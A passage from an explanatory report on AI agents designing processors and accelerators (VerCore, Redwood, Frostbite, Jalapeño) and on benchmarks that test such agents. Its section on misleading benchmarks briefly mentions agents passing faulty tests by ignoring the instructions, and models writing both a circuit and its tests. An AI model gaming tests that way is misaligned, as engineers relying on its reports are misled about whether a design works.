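The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. At 1.5 cycles per instruction or better, the chip would run about a billion instructions per second. Krishna and colleagues compare the score to that of an Intel Celeron SU2300, a 1.2 GHz laptop processor that they date to mid-2011.

The comparison is fair for CoreMark but makes VerCore look better as a product than it is. The Celeron was a finished chip with caches (fast memory close to the processor) and circuits for fractional numbers, and VerCore has neither. The specification also assumed a cache that responds within half a clock cycle, or about 340 picoseconds, which somebody would still have to design. The paper's title describes VerCore as "Linux-capable", but the test programs named in the paper are CoreMark and MD5, a short program that computes checksums.

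VerCore is also tiny, at 2,809 square micrometres. About 290,000 copies would fit in the area of Nvidia's H100. Its layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. No foundry manufactures in ASAP7, so engineers would have to repeat the physical design with a foundry's kit before tape-out. Verkor promised to publish the RTL and build scripts, which would let outsiders check the result.

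### Where the agent went wrong

Krishna and colleagues report that the agent's architectural judgement was poor, and they conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide it. Its early designs passed along results that were needed before they had reached their registers by routes that were too long, and the agent recognised the problem only after seeing the timing reports. On another occasion, it responded to late signals by trying to add pipeline stages when it should have looked for a simpler cause.

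The agent also sometimes read RTL as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter signal path, but a single line can describe a long chain of gates. Krishna and colleagues attribute this habit to the large amount of software in the models' training data. The agent eventually corrected such errors using timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

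The third weakness is that the specification had to be precise and measurable. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. With the limit, it added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked its own progress. Much of the skill in the project therefore went into writing the 219-word specification, and someone who did not know which limits to set would probably have got a worse processor.

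### Version 2.0 and its four designs

Verkor did the VerCore work in December 2025. By May 2026 it had rebuilt the agent around models released that April, and Krishna and colleagues had presented four new designs. The table compares them with VerCore. Token cost is relative to VerCore's, and the speeds are estimates from layout software.

| Design | Main result | Tests | Token cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
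| VerCore (version 1) | 1.48 GHz in an academic 7 nm kit | Programs compared with Spike | 1 | 12 |
| Adder for 32-bit fractional numbers | 896 MHz on an FPGA | 918,000 inputs | 2.1 | 9 |
| Network switch that sums data during AI training | Sums data as fast as it arrives | About 23,000 packets | 0.8 | 4 |
| AES encryption circuit | Over 100 gigabits per second on an FPGA, over 400 in the academic kit | Official test cases and about 100,000 random inputs | 4 | 48 |
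| VerTQ, an inference accelerator | 125 MHz on an FPGA | A small language model reading 64 tokens | 12 | 80 |

The encryption circuit shows most clearly that the agent can fit a design to its hardware. For the FPGA, it built the central step from the lookup tables that FPGAs provide. For the 7-nanometre version, it divided the work into a 60-stage pipeline instead. The network switch tested whether the agent could add a feature to an existing open-source design. But the instructions for the switch were far more detailed, down to the number of adders and the format of each packet, so the agent had fewer choices to make.

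VerTQ is the most ambitious of the four. It implements TurboQuant, Google's compression method for language models, in hardware. Verkor's staff gave the agent the research paper, an existing software version and about a page of instructions, which specified the FPGA and clock rate and excluded error handling. The agent chose the architecture. The circuit sits between a processor and its memory and contains 5,129 arithmetic units. Krishna and colleagues estimate that it would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16-nanometre process.

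To produce each token, a language model scores how relevant every earlier token is and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ − m) ÷ sum of e^(sⱼ − m) over all earlier tokens j

Here s is a token's score and m is the highest score, so the exponents are never positive. VerTQ does this calculation on the compressed data, so it doesn't have to move the full-size numbers in and out of memory.

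The exponential is expensive to compute in hardware, so the agent replaced it with a polynomial. Its tests then revealed that the polynomial was too inaccurate for some negative exponents, and it switched to one of the fifth degree:

e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120

At x = −1, for example, stopping at the cubic term gives 0.333, whereas all six terms give 0.367. The true value is 0.368. Such faults were hard to isolate because VerTQ rounds numbers differently from the reference software. Small differences were normal, but any of them could have hidden a real bug, so the agent had to trace each one to its cause.

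The test of the complete system was much weaker than the tests of its parts. It covered all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, but used only 64 tokens of text. Krishna and colleagues attribute the short length to a shortage of simulation servers and say 32,000 tokens, 500 times as many, would be more suitable. The sum in the formula above had at most 64 terms, so the test could not reveal rounding errors that build up over a long document. The system also ran only in simulation, because the instructions did not yet call for connecting it to a physical FPGA.

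Verification and timing used the most tokens, much as they take up most of a human team's time. Krishna and colleagues seem too generous in saying the new version effectively solves the old problem with architectural judgement. By their own account, it still proposed complicated RTL changes when a small change to the layout scripts would have been enough, and it sometimes aimed for unrealistic clock rates. It could also spend 20 minutes checking the answer to a simple question, such as how many arithmetic units a design had. The main bottleneck was now the time people needed to review its work.

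### Whether the models had seen the answer

Some people in the industry objected that VerCore proved little, because the models' training data may have included open-source RISC-V processors. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious" but offer VerTQ as a harder case, since they know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant.

The objection has some merit for VerCore. Five-stage processors are a standard exercise in university courses, and Krishna and colleagues note that the agent rediscovered a feature of the original MIPS processor, a classic 1980s design. VerCore's multiplier also followed a well-known design. The same doubt applies to the encryption circuit, because AES has been a standard for over 20 years.

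VerTQ is much better evidence than VerCore that the agent can do more than reproduce a known design. The models' training data may have included circuits for each of VerTQ's parts, but the agent had to combine them for a new algorithm and fit the result to a particular FPGA. Human engineers also build new chips largely from familiar parts. Memorised code would not have been enough even for VerCore, because the agent still had to find its own bugs and meet a timing target. Familiarity matters more for predicting how the agent would cope with an unusual architecture, which offers fewer examples to learn from.

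### Redwood

Architect Labs, a startup whose two founders are both about 20, raised $24 million in June 2026 and announced an accelerator called Redwood that August. Redwood is meant for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI models on little power. Two human architects wrote its high-level specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI system then produced everything below that level in under two weeks: a performance model, the RTL, the tests, formal proofs, the firmware and the programs that run AI models on the chip.

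People therefore made the main architectural choices, and the company later said that for Redwood its AI had been "given an architecture". Architect Labs says the system can rebuild and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for some full-chip tests that depend on the speed of commercial software. If so, architects could try dozens of ideas in the time a conventional team needs for one or two. For a company that designs many chips, this faster iteration could matter more than the two-week figure.

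The tests reached at least 95% coverage on every block. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of listed situations that they try. Neither guarantees that the tests' expected answers were right. The same AI system wrote the design and the tests, so a misread specification could have caused the same error in both. VerCore had some protection against this because Spike was independent. Redwood's main protection is that it runs real models, which would probably produce nonsense if an important part were wrong. Architect Labs also reports that the first version it moved from simulation to an FPGA had no bugs, though rare faults can take far longer to appear.

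### What the company measured and what it projected

A small version, Redwood Nano, runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz. It has run open models with several billion parameters from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. This is a step beyond VerTQ, which had only run in simulation.

Architect Labs used its FPGA measurements to estimate how Redwood would perform if made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, then compared the estimate with a real Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. It projects 1.75 times the throughput at 1.9 times lower power, which it gives as a 3.4-fold gain in work per watt.

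A task takes roughly as many clock cycles on an FPGA as on the finished chip, but the clock rates differ. A design that needs 25 million cycles per token would produce 10 tokens per second at 250 MHz and, if memory could keep up, 40 at 1 GHz. A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 2 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for every token, so 40 tokens per second would require about 80 gigabytes per second. The projected throughput therefore depends on the assumed clock rate and memory bandwidth as well as on the design.

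In the same week, Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 for the first half of 2027, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*. Nvidia promises twice the inference performance of the current Super version, or 40% less power at the same performance. If Architect Labs measured the Super version, the new module would be faster than Redwood, but Redwood would still do about twice as much work per watt on paper. Neither product had reached customers when the companies published these figures.

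Outside engineers were impressed but cautious. Hao Zheng of the University of Central Florida praised the speed of the work but noted that other startups and Synopsys also use AI to design chips, according to 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report. Matthew Guthaus of the University of California, Santa Cruz noted that Redwood had not taped out and warned that AI can make silly mistakes that cost millions if nobody catches them before manufacture. Ebrahim Hussain, the company's chief executive, replied that its AI checks its own work. That does not fully answer Guthaus, because an AI that misunderstands the specification may repeat the error when it checks. Jon Peddie, a graphics analyst, was also cautious, writing in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood "remains a prototype and a projection".

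### Frostbite and the choice of architecture

In November 2026 Architect Labs had its agents design the architecture as well. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presents a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set, which the agents designed from a set of example programs through to a final layout. Frostbite represents a program as a network of small, independent steps. Conventional processors use chip area and power to determine which instructions depend on each other, whereas Frostbite's programs already contain that information.

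The company reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core on 25 programs. On the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83 times, according to Downing (2026), *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If the overall figure is a simple average, the ten programs used for tuning averaged about 5.7 times, so tuning accounts for only part of the reported gain.

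These results also predate manufacture. Three of the programs follow a standard benchmark at one sixty-fourth of its usual size, which may favour a processor that relies on small local memories. Even so, Frostbite weakens the view that agents can only implement architectures that people give them. The agents' initial judgement was still unreliable, much as Verkor had found. They started from a 141-page proposal, which the project discarded after the first RTL because many of its estimates were well off.

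### The distance to a manufactured chip

The table compares the two Verkor designs with Redwood.

| | VerCore | VerTQ | Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.0028 mm², without caches | 5,129 arithmetic units, about 5.7 mm² (estimated) | Full accelerator; a small version fits on an FPGA |
| Human input | 219-word specification | Research paper, software version and short instructions | Specification by two architects |
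| AI working time | 12 hours | About 80 hours | Under two weeks |
| Main checks | Programs compared with Spike | Modules compared with Python code; full system on 64 tokens | At least 95% coverage, formal proofs, real models on an FPGA |
| Distance from a product | Layout in an academic kit that no foundry uses | FPGA layout, tested in simulation | Runs on an FPGA; no tape-out |

Redwood is the closest to a product, but its manufacturing plans are unsettled. 凤凰网 reports that Hussain plans to have TSMC manufacture it but has set no date because the AI keeps improving the design. The published projection is for a Samsung process, so a TSMC chip would need new estimates.

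Small designs can reach a factory much more cheaply on a community shuttle, a manufacturing run in which many designs share the cost of one set of masks. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents and taped out a design on such a shuttle in five weeks. Verkor could test a processor as small as VerCore in the same way, after redoing the layout for an older process. A shuttle would be less useful for a large accelerator, which needs far more silicon, as well as fast memory beside it.

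Krishna and colleagues expect that agents will eventually let teams tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. VerCore alone is too small to support that forecast, although they say the agent also fixed faults in a much larger processor design. They also expect companies to design chips for markets that are now too small to justify the expense. If they are right, foundries will receive more designs, and each new chip that sells will compete for the same limited manufacturing capacity.

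## Tests of how well AI agents design hardware

Verkor and Architect Labs chose which of their designs to publish, so their reports reveal little about how often their agents fail. In 2026 several research groups published counts of failures as well as successes. They found that agents can write thousands of lines of working RTL, but many designs that pass their tests still contain faults.

### AIChipBench

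The largest of these studies, *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested four AI agents on designing FPGA accelerators for small open language models, such as versions of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2. The agents ran on OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6 and on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They made 9,136 attempts, each with fixed limits on time, tool use and output.

In the first set of tasks, an agent wrote the RTL and debugged it against visible tests. Wang and colleagues then froze the design and graded it on hidden tests with new inputs, resets and memory delays. A design counted as correct only if its outputs and stored values matched a trusted software model bit for bit and synthesis software accepted it. In the second set, the agent received a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more FPGA logic.

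| Agent | Built a correct design | Sped up a correct design | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.2% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
| Sol 5.6 | 62.4% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 52.4% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

The overall score is the product of the two success rates. For Fable 5.1, this is 0.522 × 0.479 = 0.25, or 25 out of 100. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Sol 5.6 is too small to mean much.

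The models could score higher than these rates under other settings. They ran at medium reasoning effort, and about a quarter of the attempts to build a design hit a limit before the agent submitted anything. In a separate experiment, raising the limits by half increased the success rate on the longest task from 40% to 59%.

Agents also succeeded more often when they adapted a working accelerator than when they started from little more than a list of modules and their connections. For the four language models that they tackled both ways, they succeeded in 58% of attempts the first way and 34% the second. Even when agents started from the list, the researchers had already decided how to divide the accelerator into modules.

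Each correct design took 24 to 31 hours of agent time, including failed attempts. This is almost certainly fast by human standards, since the reference designs have about 6,800 to 31,900 lines of RTL, but the study did not time engineers on the same tasks.

### Errors in stored values

The agents' most characteristic errors involved stored values. A language model reuses results from earlier tokens, so an accelerator that stores a wrong value may still produce the right token now and a wrong one later. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a small circuit that saved each result as soon as it was ready, even if the next module was too busy to accept it, so a delay made the circuit save the same result twice. The stored values were wrong from the second step, but the circuit did not choose a wrong token until the sixth, so a test that compared only the first five tokens would have missed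 the error.

The researchers also varied how much the agents were told about a failed test. When the agents saw only the wrong outputs, they succeeded in 37.5% of attempts. The success rate rose to 54% when they were also told that some stored value was wrong, and to 77% when they were told which one. Agent time per correct design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Better debugging tools could therefore improve results considerably without a better model.

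Passing the hidden tests did not guarantee a correct design either. The researchers ran 69 accepted designs on 32 new token sequences each, and 45 failed at least one sequence within the 32 steps their original tests had covered. When the runs continued to 256 steps, all 69 failed at least one. Most individual sequences were still correct at 32 steps. The researchers do not say how they selected the 69 designs, so the failure rate may not be typical. Even so, the results add to the doubts about Verkor's short test of VerTQ.

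In 37% of attempts to speed up a correct design, the agent finished without a correct one. Successful attempts typically made the design 12–17% faster. Gains like these would help with chip supply, but a commercial accelerator that engineers have already tuned probably has less room for improvement than these FPGA designs did.

### Architectural knowledge or numerical search

In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) tested whether an agent can choose an architecture, which AIChipBench's agents did not do. They also tested whether the agent uses knowledge of chips or simply tries numbers until something works. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to set 15 parameters of a GPU, including the number of cores, the size and speed of the caches, and the shape of the units that multiply matrices. A simulator estimated how long each design would take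 to perform nine matrix multiplications.

The agent's designs had to stay within two physical limits based on Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. A design could not be larger than the A100, which covers about 701 square millimetres in the simulator. The same circuits take up only 515 square millimetres in a newer manufacturing process, so the agent had 186 left for more cores or cache. A design could also need no more than about 77 millimetres of chip edge, where the connections to high-bandwidth memory sit. Memory bandwidth was fixed, so the agent could not gain speed by adding faster memory.

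The agent tried to minimise a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × new time ÷ reference time) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose one multiplication has three times the weight of another. A design that cuts the first one's time by 10% but increases the second one's by 20% scores (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.2) ÷ 4 = 0.975, a slight improvement.

The agent worked on two versions of the problem, both with the same possible designs. In one it saw the parameters' real names, such as "L2 cache". In the other it saw only x0 to x14, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the simulator's results had no meaningful labels. Some runs added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the search and suggested where to look next. The table gives the estimated time for all nine multiplications, in microseconds.

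| Parameters | Critic | Best run | Average run | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | No | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named | Yes | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous | Yes | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous | No | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |
| Nvidia H200, for comparison | – | 750.1 | – | – |
| Nvidia A100, for comparison | – | 910.3 | – | – |

Both knowledge and search contributed to the agent's gains. Without names or a critic, the agent's average run cut 90 microseconds from the A100's time. With names it cut 191, so search alone accounts for just under half of the average gain. The best run without names achieved 80% of the gain of the best run with names, and matched the H200. Names also reduced the number of simulations by 70%, which would matter more if each simulation took hours.

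Sharan and colleagues conclude that a critic can largely replace architectural knowledge. This holds for the best runs, where the critic closed about three quarters of the gap, but it closed only 39% of the gap between the averages.

The agent's notes also suggest that it used the parameter names to reason. In one run, it decided the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more cores. When one of the multiplications then slowed down, the agent concluded that its theory was wrong. With anonymous parameters, it only recorded which numbers scored well. However, real names may also have helped the agent recall the specifications of existing GPUs, which is different from understanding why they work.

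There were only five or six runs of each kind, and blind search looks good partly because many different designs scored almost equally well. A design that beats the H200 by 5% on nine multiplications in a simulator is not necessarily a better product, since the H200 has to run everything its customers need.

### A cryptographic accelerator in service

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows a single design through to a working product. The accelerator runs ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Both are intended to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The design runs on an FPGA mounted on a plug-in card. Nobody manufactured a chip to this design, although the paper calls it "deployed silicon".

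Between January and June 2026, Claude models wrote the RTL, tests and host software, ran the design tools and helped debug the card. One developer set the tasks, reviewed everything before it was used and made all decisions about the physical hardware. The team logged 232 tasks and counted 71.6% as successful, meaning that they eventually met their goal, with or without human corrections. The success rate was 85% for documentation, 74% for fixing bugs and 70% for verification, but only 53% for synthesis and optimisation and 50% for getting the design to work on the card.

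The developer corrected the AI's work in 88 of the 179 tasks with usable records. The developer corrected circuit logic most often, especially signals that arrived in the wrong order. Documentation and host software came next.

Park and colleagues argue that the AI struggled when the evidence it needed existed only in the physical hardware, not in a file it could read. This is plausible, but stricter marking could also explain the result, since hardware outputs had to match a reference exactly, while the developer judged the documentation. The project had only one developer and one family of models, so its results are not enough to separate the two explanations.

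The most instructive fault was in the signature circuit. To sign a message, ML-DSA generates a candidate signature and checks that its numbers are within set limits. If any number is too large, it generates another candidate. The FPGA's memory took two clock cycles to deliver each number, and the circuit made its decision before the last one or two had arrived, so it accepted a candidate if the only number over the limit was at the end.

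The circuit passed all the standard tests, which compare its results with known answers for a fixed set of inputs. It also passed about 84,000 randomised checks on the card, after which the AI reported no failures. In a later randomised run, the circuit accepted the fifth candidate for one message when it should have continued to the eighth. The resulting signature was invalid, so a recipient would have rejected it. The team extended the check by one or two clock cycles, and the card then passed 779,945 checks in eight hours without a failure.

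Other faults also appeared only on the live card. An old command remained after a reset and blocked data transfers about once in 20 attempts, but the test program recovered automatically, which hid the problem for weeks. If the card checked two signatures in a row without a reset in between, it always rejected the second. In several such cases, the AI or the developer first blamed the wrong component, including three faults that seemed to be in the circuit but were in the host software.

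### Processors on an FPGA and student chips

An FPGA can also reveal performance problems that a short simulation misses. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had agents turn a very simple RISC-V processor into one that can start three instructions at once and run them out of order. GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work, and a smaller Qwen model wrote and tested the code. A human set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. To be accepted, a design had to give the same output in a full simulation and in two runs on the FPGA.

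The final processor scored 5.61 per megahertz on the CoreMark test and ran at 130 MHz, up from 1.36 at 25 MHz, making it about 21 times as fast. Its score per megahertz is 12% higher than that of the human-designed NaxRiscv processor. But judging by its published figures, NaxRiscv is slightly faster overall and uses less than half the logic, although it ran on a faster grade of FPGA.

One change to the processor's branch prediction looked like an improvement over 10 rounds of CoreMark but needed 10% more clock cycles over 8,000 rounds. From round 238 on, the processor delayed certain memory reads unnecessarily. The FPGA run took 25 minutes including setup, compared with almost four hours for the simulation, so the agents could reject the change much sooner.

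A result can also depend on the manufacturing process. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, had Claude Opus 4.6 shorten the slowest signal paths in a large open-source processor. The agent doubled the estimated clock speed in an open 130-nanometre process for $202 in model fees, and the processor still ran 25 trillion instructions of standard test programs correctly. In a commercial 16-nanometre process, only the agent's first change helped. The agent had never seen timing reports for that process, because the researchers could not share the foundry's confidential data with a public AI model. Any company that wants to use a public model on an advanced chip faces the same obstacle.

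Beginners have also used AI to produce chip designs for manufacture. In the AI Hardware Design League, a competition run from the University of Arizona, students prompt a language model to write RTL and then use conventional software to check it and lay it out. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) reports that 604 people in 108 teams took part in 2026, that 69% of them had never used Verilog, and that only 22 teams finished.

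The organisers sent two winning student designs for manufacture in a 130-nanometre process. One is an encryption circuit and the other is a controller that checks data for errors. Each is connected to a small RISC-V processor. Checks confirmed that both layouts obey the factory's rules and match the intended circuit, but not that the circuit itself is correct. There was no comparison group without AI, so the effect of the language models cannot be separated from that of the mentors and templates.

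### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Agents score higher on older benchmarks than in these studies. *CktFormalizer* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94.2% of the problems in VerilogEval, a widely used benchmark. The same model, listed as Sol 5.6, built a correct accelerator in 62% of AIChipBench attempts.

Design size explains part of the difference. The 156 problems in VerilogEval and the 50 in RTLLM, another common benchmark, each require only a single module, according to *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026). A typical RTLLM design has about 50 lines. Such problems hardly test whether an agent can make dozens of modules work together, and many AIChipBench designs failed at that task.

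Models may also have seen the answers. In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that VerilogEval and RTLLM problems had leaked into training data. One of their methods checks whether a model assigns relatively high probability to even the least predictable parts of a text, which would suggest it was trained on that text. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) summarises the result as contamination rates near 100% for VerilogEval in most commercial models. The evidence is indirect, and short textbook circuits tend to look alike whoever writes them, so a model might predict one well without having seen it. Even so, a high score on these problems is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new design.

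Some of the tests are wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) lists three VerilogEval problems whose tests contradict the instructions and five RTLLM problems with unreliable tests. An agent that sees the test results can pass by ignoring the instructions. The risk is greater when one model writes both the circuit and its test, as Architect Labs' system did for Redwood. In an example from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a model worked out an expected answer incorrectly and wrote it into the test.

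One remedy is to check the tests by planting faults in a correct design and counting how many the tests catch. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several recent systems that use this approach. AIChipBench's visible tests caught only 3 of 48 planted faults, while its full grading caught 43 and rejected none of 56 correct designs.

### How a faulty circuit passes 1,000 random tests

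Consider a circuit that removes the minus sign from a 16-bit number, so that −5 becomes 5. Sixteen bits can represent whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The usual way to change a number's sign is to flip every bit and add one, and this works for every negative number except the lowest:

- −32,768 is 1000 0000 0000 0000
- flipping every bit gives 0111 1111 1111 1111
- adding one gives 1000 0000 0000 0000, which is −32,768 again

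Suppose the specification says that the circuit should return 32,767 in this case, the closest value available. The circuit is then wrong for exactly one of its 65,536 possible inputs. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss that input is:

(1 − 1/65,536)^1,000 ≈ 98.5%

It would take about 196,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Trying all 65,536 inputs would be easier, but that quickly becomes impractical for larger circuits. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Circuits that store values are even harder to test, because a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs.

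An experienced engineer would deliberately test −32,768, since extreme values often cause errors. The signature fault was harder to anticipate because it depended on how many candidates the circuit had rejected and where the last oversized number was.

### What formal proof adds

A formal tool treats the circuit and its specification as mathematical statements and searches for any input for which the circuit's output violates the specification. For the sign-removing circuit, it would return −32,768. Once the fault was fixed, it would prove that no such input remained, without trying the inputs one by one. *ARES* (2026) uses both approaches. An agent's rewritten circuit must match the original on 10,000 random inputs, and a formal tool must then prove the two equivalent.

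*VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that a proof needs a trusted reference and more computing power than simulation. A proof may also cover only a limited number of clock cycles, because the number of possible states grows quickly. AIChipBench's checks of this kind covered 32 cycles on simplified versions of the control circuit.

A proof also can't show that the specification is right. When *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation* tried its method on problems whose instructions contradicted their tests, the designs provably met the formal specification but failed the tests. The tests were at fault in that case, but a design could just as well be proved to meet a specification that someone had written incorrectly. A proof about the RTL would also have missed the faults in the cryptographic card's host software. Formal proof can remove much of the doubt about whether an agent's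 circuit meets its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should require and test the finished hardware.

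## Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI designed with its own models

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first accelerator and, unlike VerCore and Redwood, has been manufactured. OpenAI (2026) announced it with the chip company Broadcom in June 2026, when samples were already running language models in the lab. That August, OpenAI's engineers presented the architecture and first results at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. OpenAI's models helped design parts of the chip and wrote some of the software that runs on it. The company planned to put the first chips into service by the end of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have announced that any were in service.

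### What the chip is for

Jalapeño is designed for inference (running a trained model to answer users), not training. Inference has two main phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer token by token and must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs.

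Some operators give the two phases to separate groups of chips, but OpenAI chose a single design for both. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the balance between prompts and answers shifts during the day, so a fixed split would leave some chips idle while others had work waiting. The table gives the main specifications.

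| Property | Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 13.4 × 10^15 operations per second |
| Memory | 216 gigabytes of HBM4, in six stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes per second |
| Power rating | 700 watts |
| Chips per rack | 128 |
| Largest connected group | 2,048 chips in 16 racks |

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* notes that these numbers are unremarkable beside those of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. That chip, from the generation before Rubin, reaches 15 × 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI's engineers focused instead on reducing the time circuits spend waiting for data. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter occupies about half a terabyte. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips can read more than a petabyte per second, so in principle it could read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. Real systems fall far short of that, partly because data must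 cross a long and crowded path from memory to the arithmetic units.

To shorten the path, the designers divided the processor into 64 slices and gave each its own slice of memory. A dedicated network handles the most common exchanges between slices, and a slower general network handles the rest.

### What AI, people and Broadcom contributed

OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom turned the design into a physical layout and supplied the networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

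AI's best-documented contribution is to the arithmetic circuits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the company's podcast that the team took components people had already optimised and used large amounts of compute to have a model look for further improvements (*Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). Shan and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the matrix units, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, became 10% smaller, and the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, became 8% smaller. OpenAI said that timing and power also improved, but did not specify the voltage, temperature and other conditions behind the comparison.

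ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a 56% gain over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format. It describes this as a gain in PPA but doesn't specify whether power, performance or area improved by 56%, so the figure can't be compared with the 8% and 10% reductions in area. The figure also applies only to the BF16 multiplier, whereas Jalapeño's peak speed is for 4-bit numbers.

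The effect on the whole chip depends on how much of it these units occupy. Suppose the matrix units originally filled 40% of the die and the vector units 10%. The space saved would be:

0.40 × 10% + 0.10 × 8% = 4.8% of the die

If the designers used all of that space for more matrix units, the chip would hold about 13% more of them. This would mostly speed up prefill, since decode depends more on memory. The gain is worthwhile for a chip that OpenAI plans to make in large numbers, though Brockman's phrase "massive area reductions" somewhat overstates it.

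AI was also used to design arithmetic circuits before Jalapeño. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to design circuits for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and each Hopper GPU contains nearly 13,000 instances of these circuits. Google's AlphaEvolve has done similar work on the TPU. OpenAI went further by using AI throughout the design process. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, described AI working overnight, reading the design tools' logs, diagnosing faults and adjusting settings. ServeTheHome reports that faster iteration let the team make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL.

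It is hard to tell how much time AI saved, because nobody designed the same chip without it. Shan and colleagues regard the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally strong team. Tom's Hardware suggests that it also helped that Broadcom could reuse logic it had already developed. Brockman said the models took weeks off the schedule and that human designers could have found all the optimisations. A saving of weeks would explain only a small part of OpenAI's lead over a typical schedule. The overnight debugging may have saved more, but OpenAI's published results do not include a figure for it.

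### Nine months, 16 months or three years

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to the same November 2025 tape-out because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI's nine months start around February 2025, at a point that ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk identifies as the first RTL. The architectural concept dates from late 2024, so OpenAI's count leaves out the early architectural work as well as the hiring.

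Nine months is still fast, and Roach (2026) describes it as half the typical time in *‘This is how AI should be used’*. But OpenAI's June announcement misleadingly described the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months". According to Shan and colleagues, production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

The whole journey from concept to volume production therefore takes about three years. The dates in the table are approximate.

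| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural concept | Late 2024 to February 2025 | 3 |
| First RTL to tape-out | February to November 2025 | 9 |
| Manufacture of samples, testing and first published results | November 2025 to August 2026 | 9 |
| Qualification, deployment and growth to volume production | August 2026 to late 2027 | 15 |
| Total | | 36 |

Suppose better AI cut the nine months of design to three and left everything else unchanged. The saving would be:

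(9 − 3) ÷ 36 = 1/6, or about 17% of the total

Even if design were instant, the total time would fall by only a quarter. Two-thirds of it comes after tape-out, when the company waits for the factory, tests the samples, corrects faults and builds up production.

A comparison with Nvidia's Rubin leads to the same conclusion. Shan and colleagues date Rubin's equivalent tape-out to October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's. About a year later, Nvidia was selling Rubin in volume, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Nvidia's advantage over that year came from manufacturing, supply contracts and experience with large product launches, none of which OpenAI could have gained by designing its chip faster.

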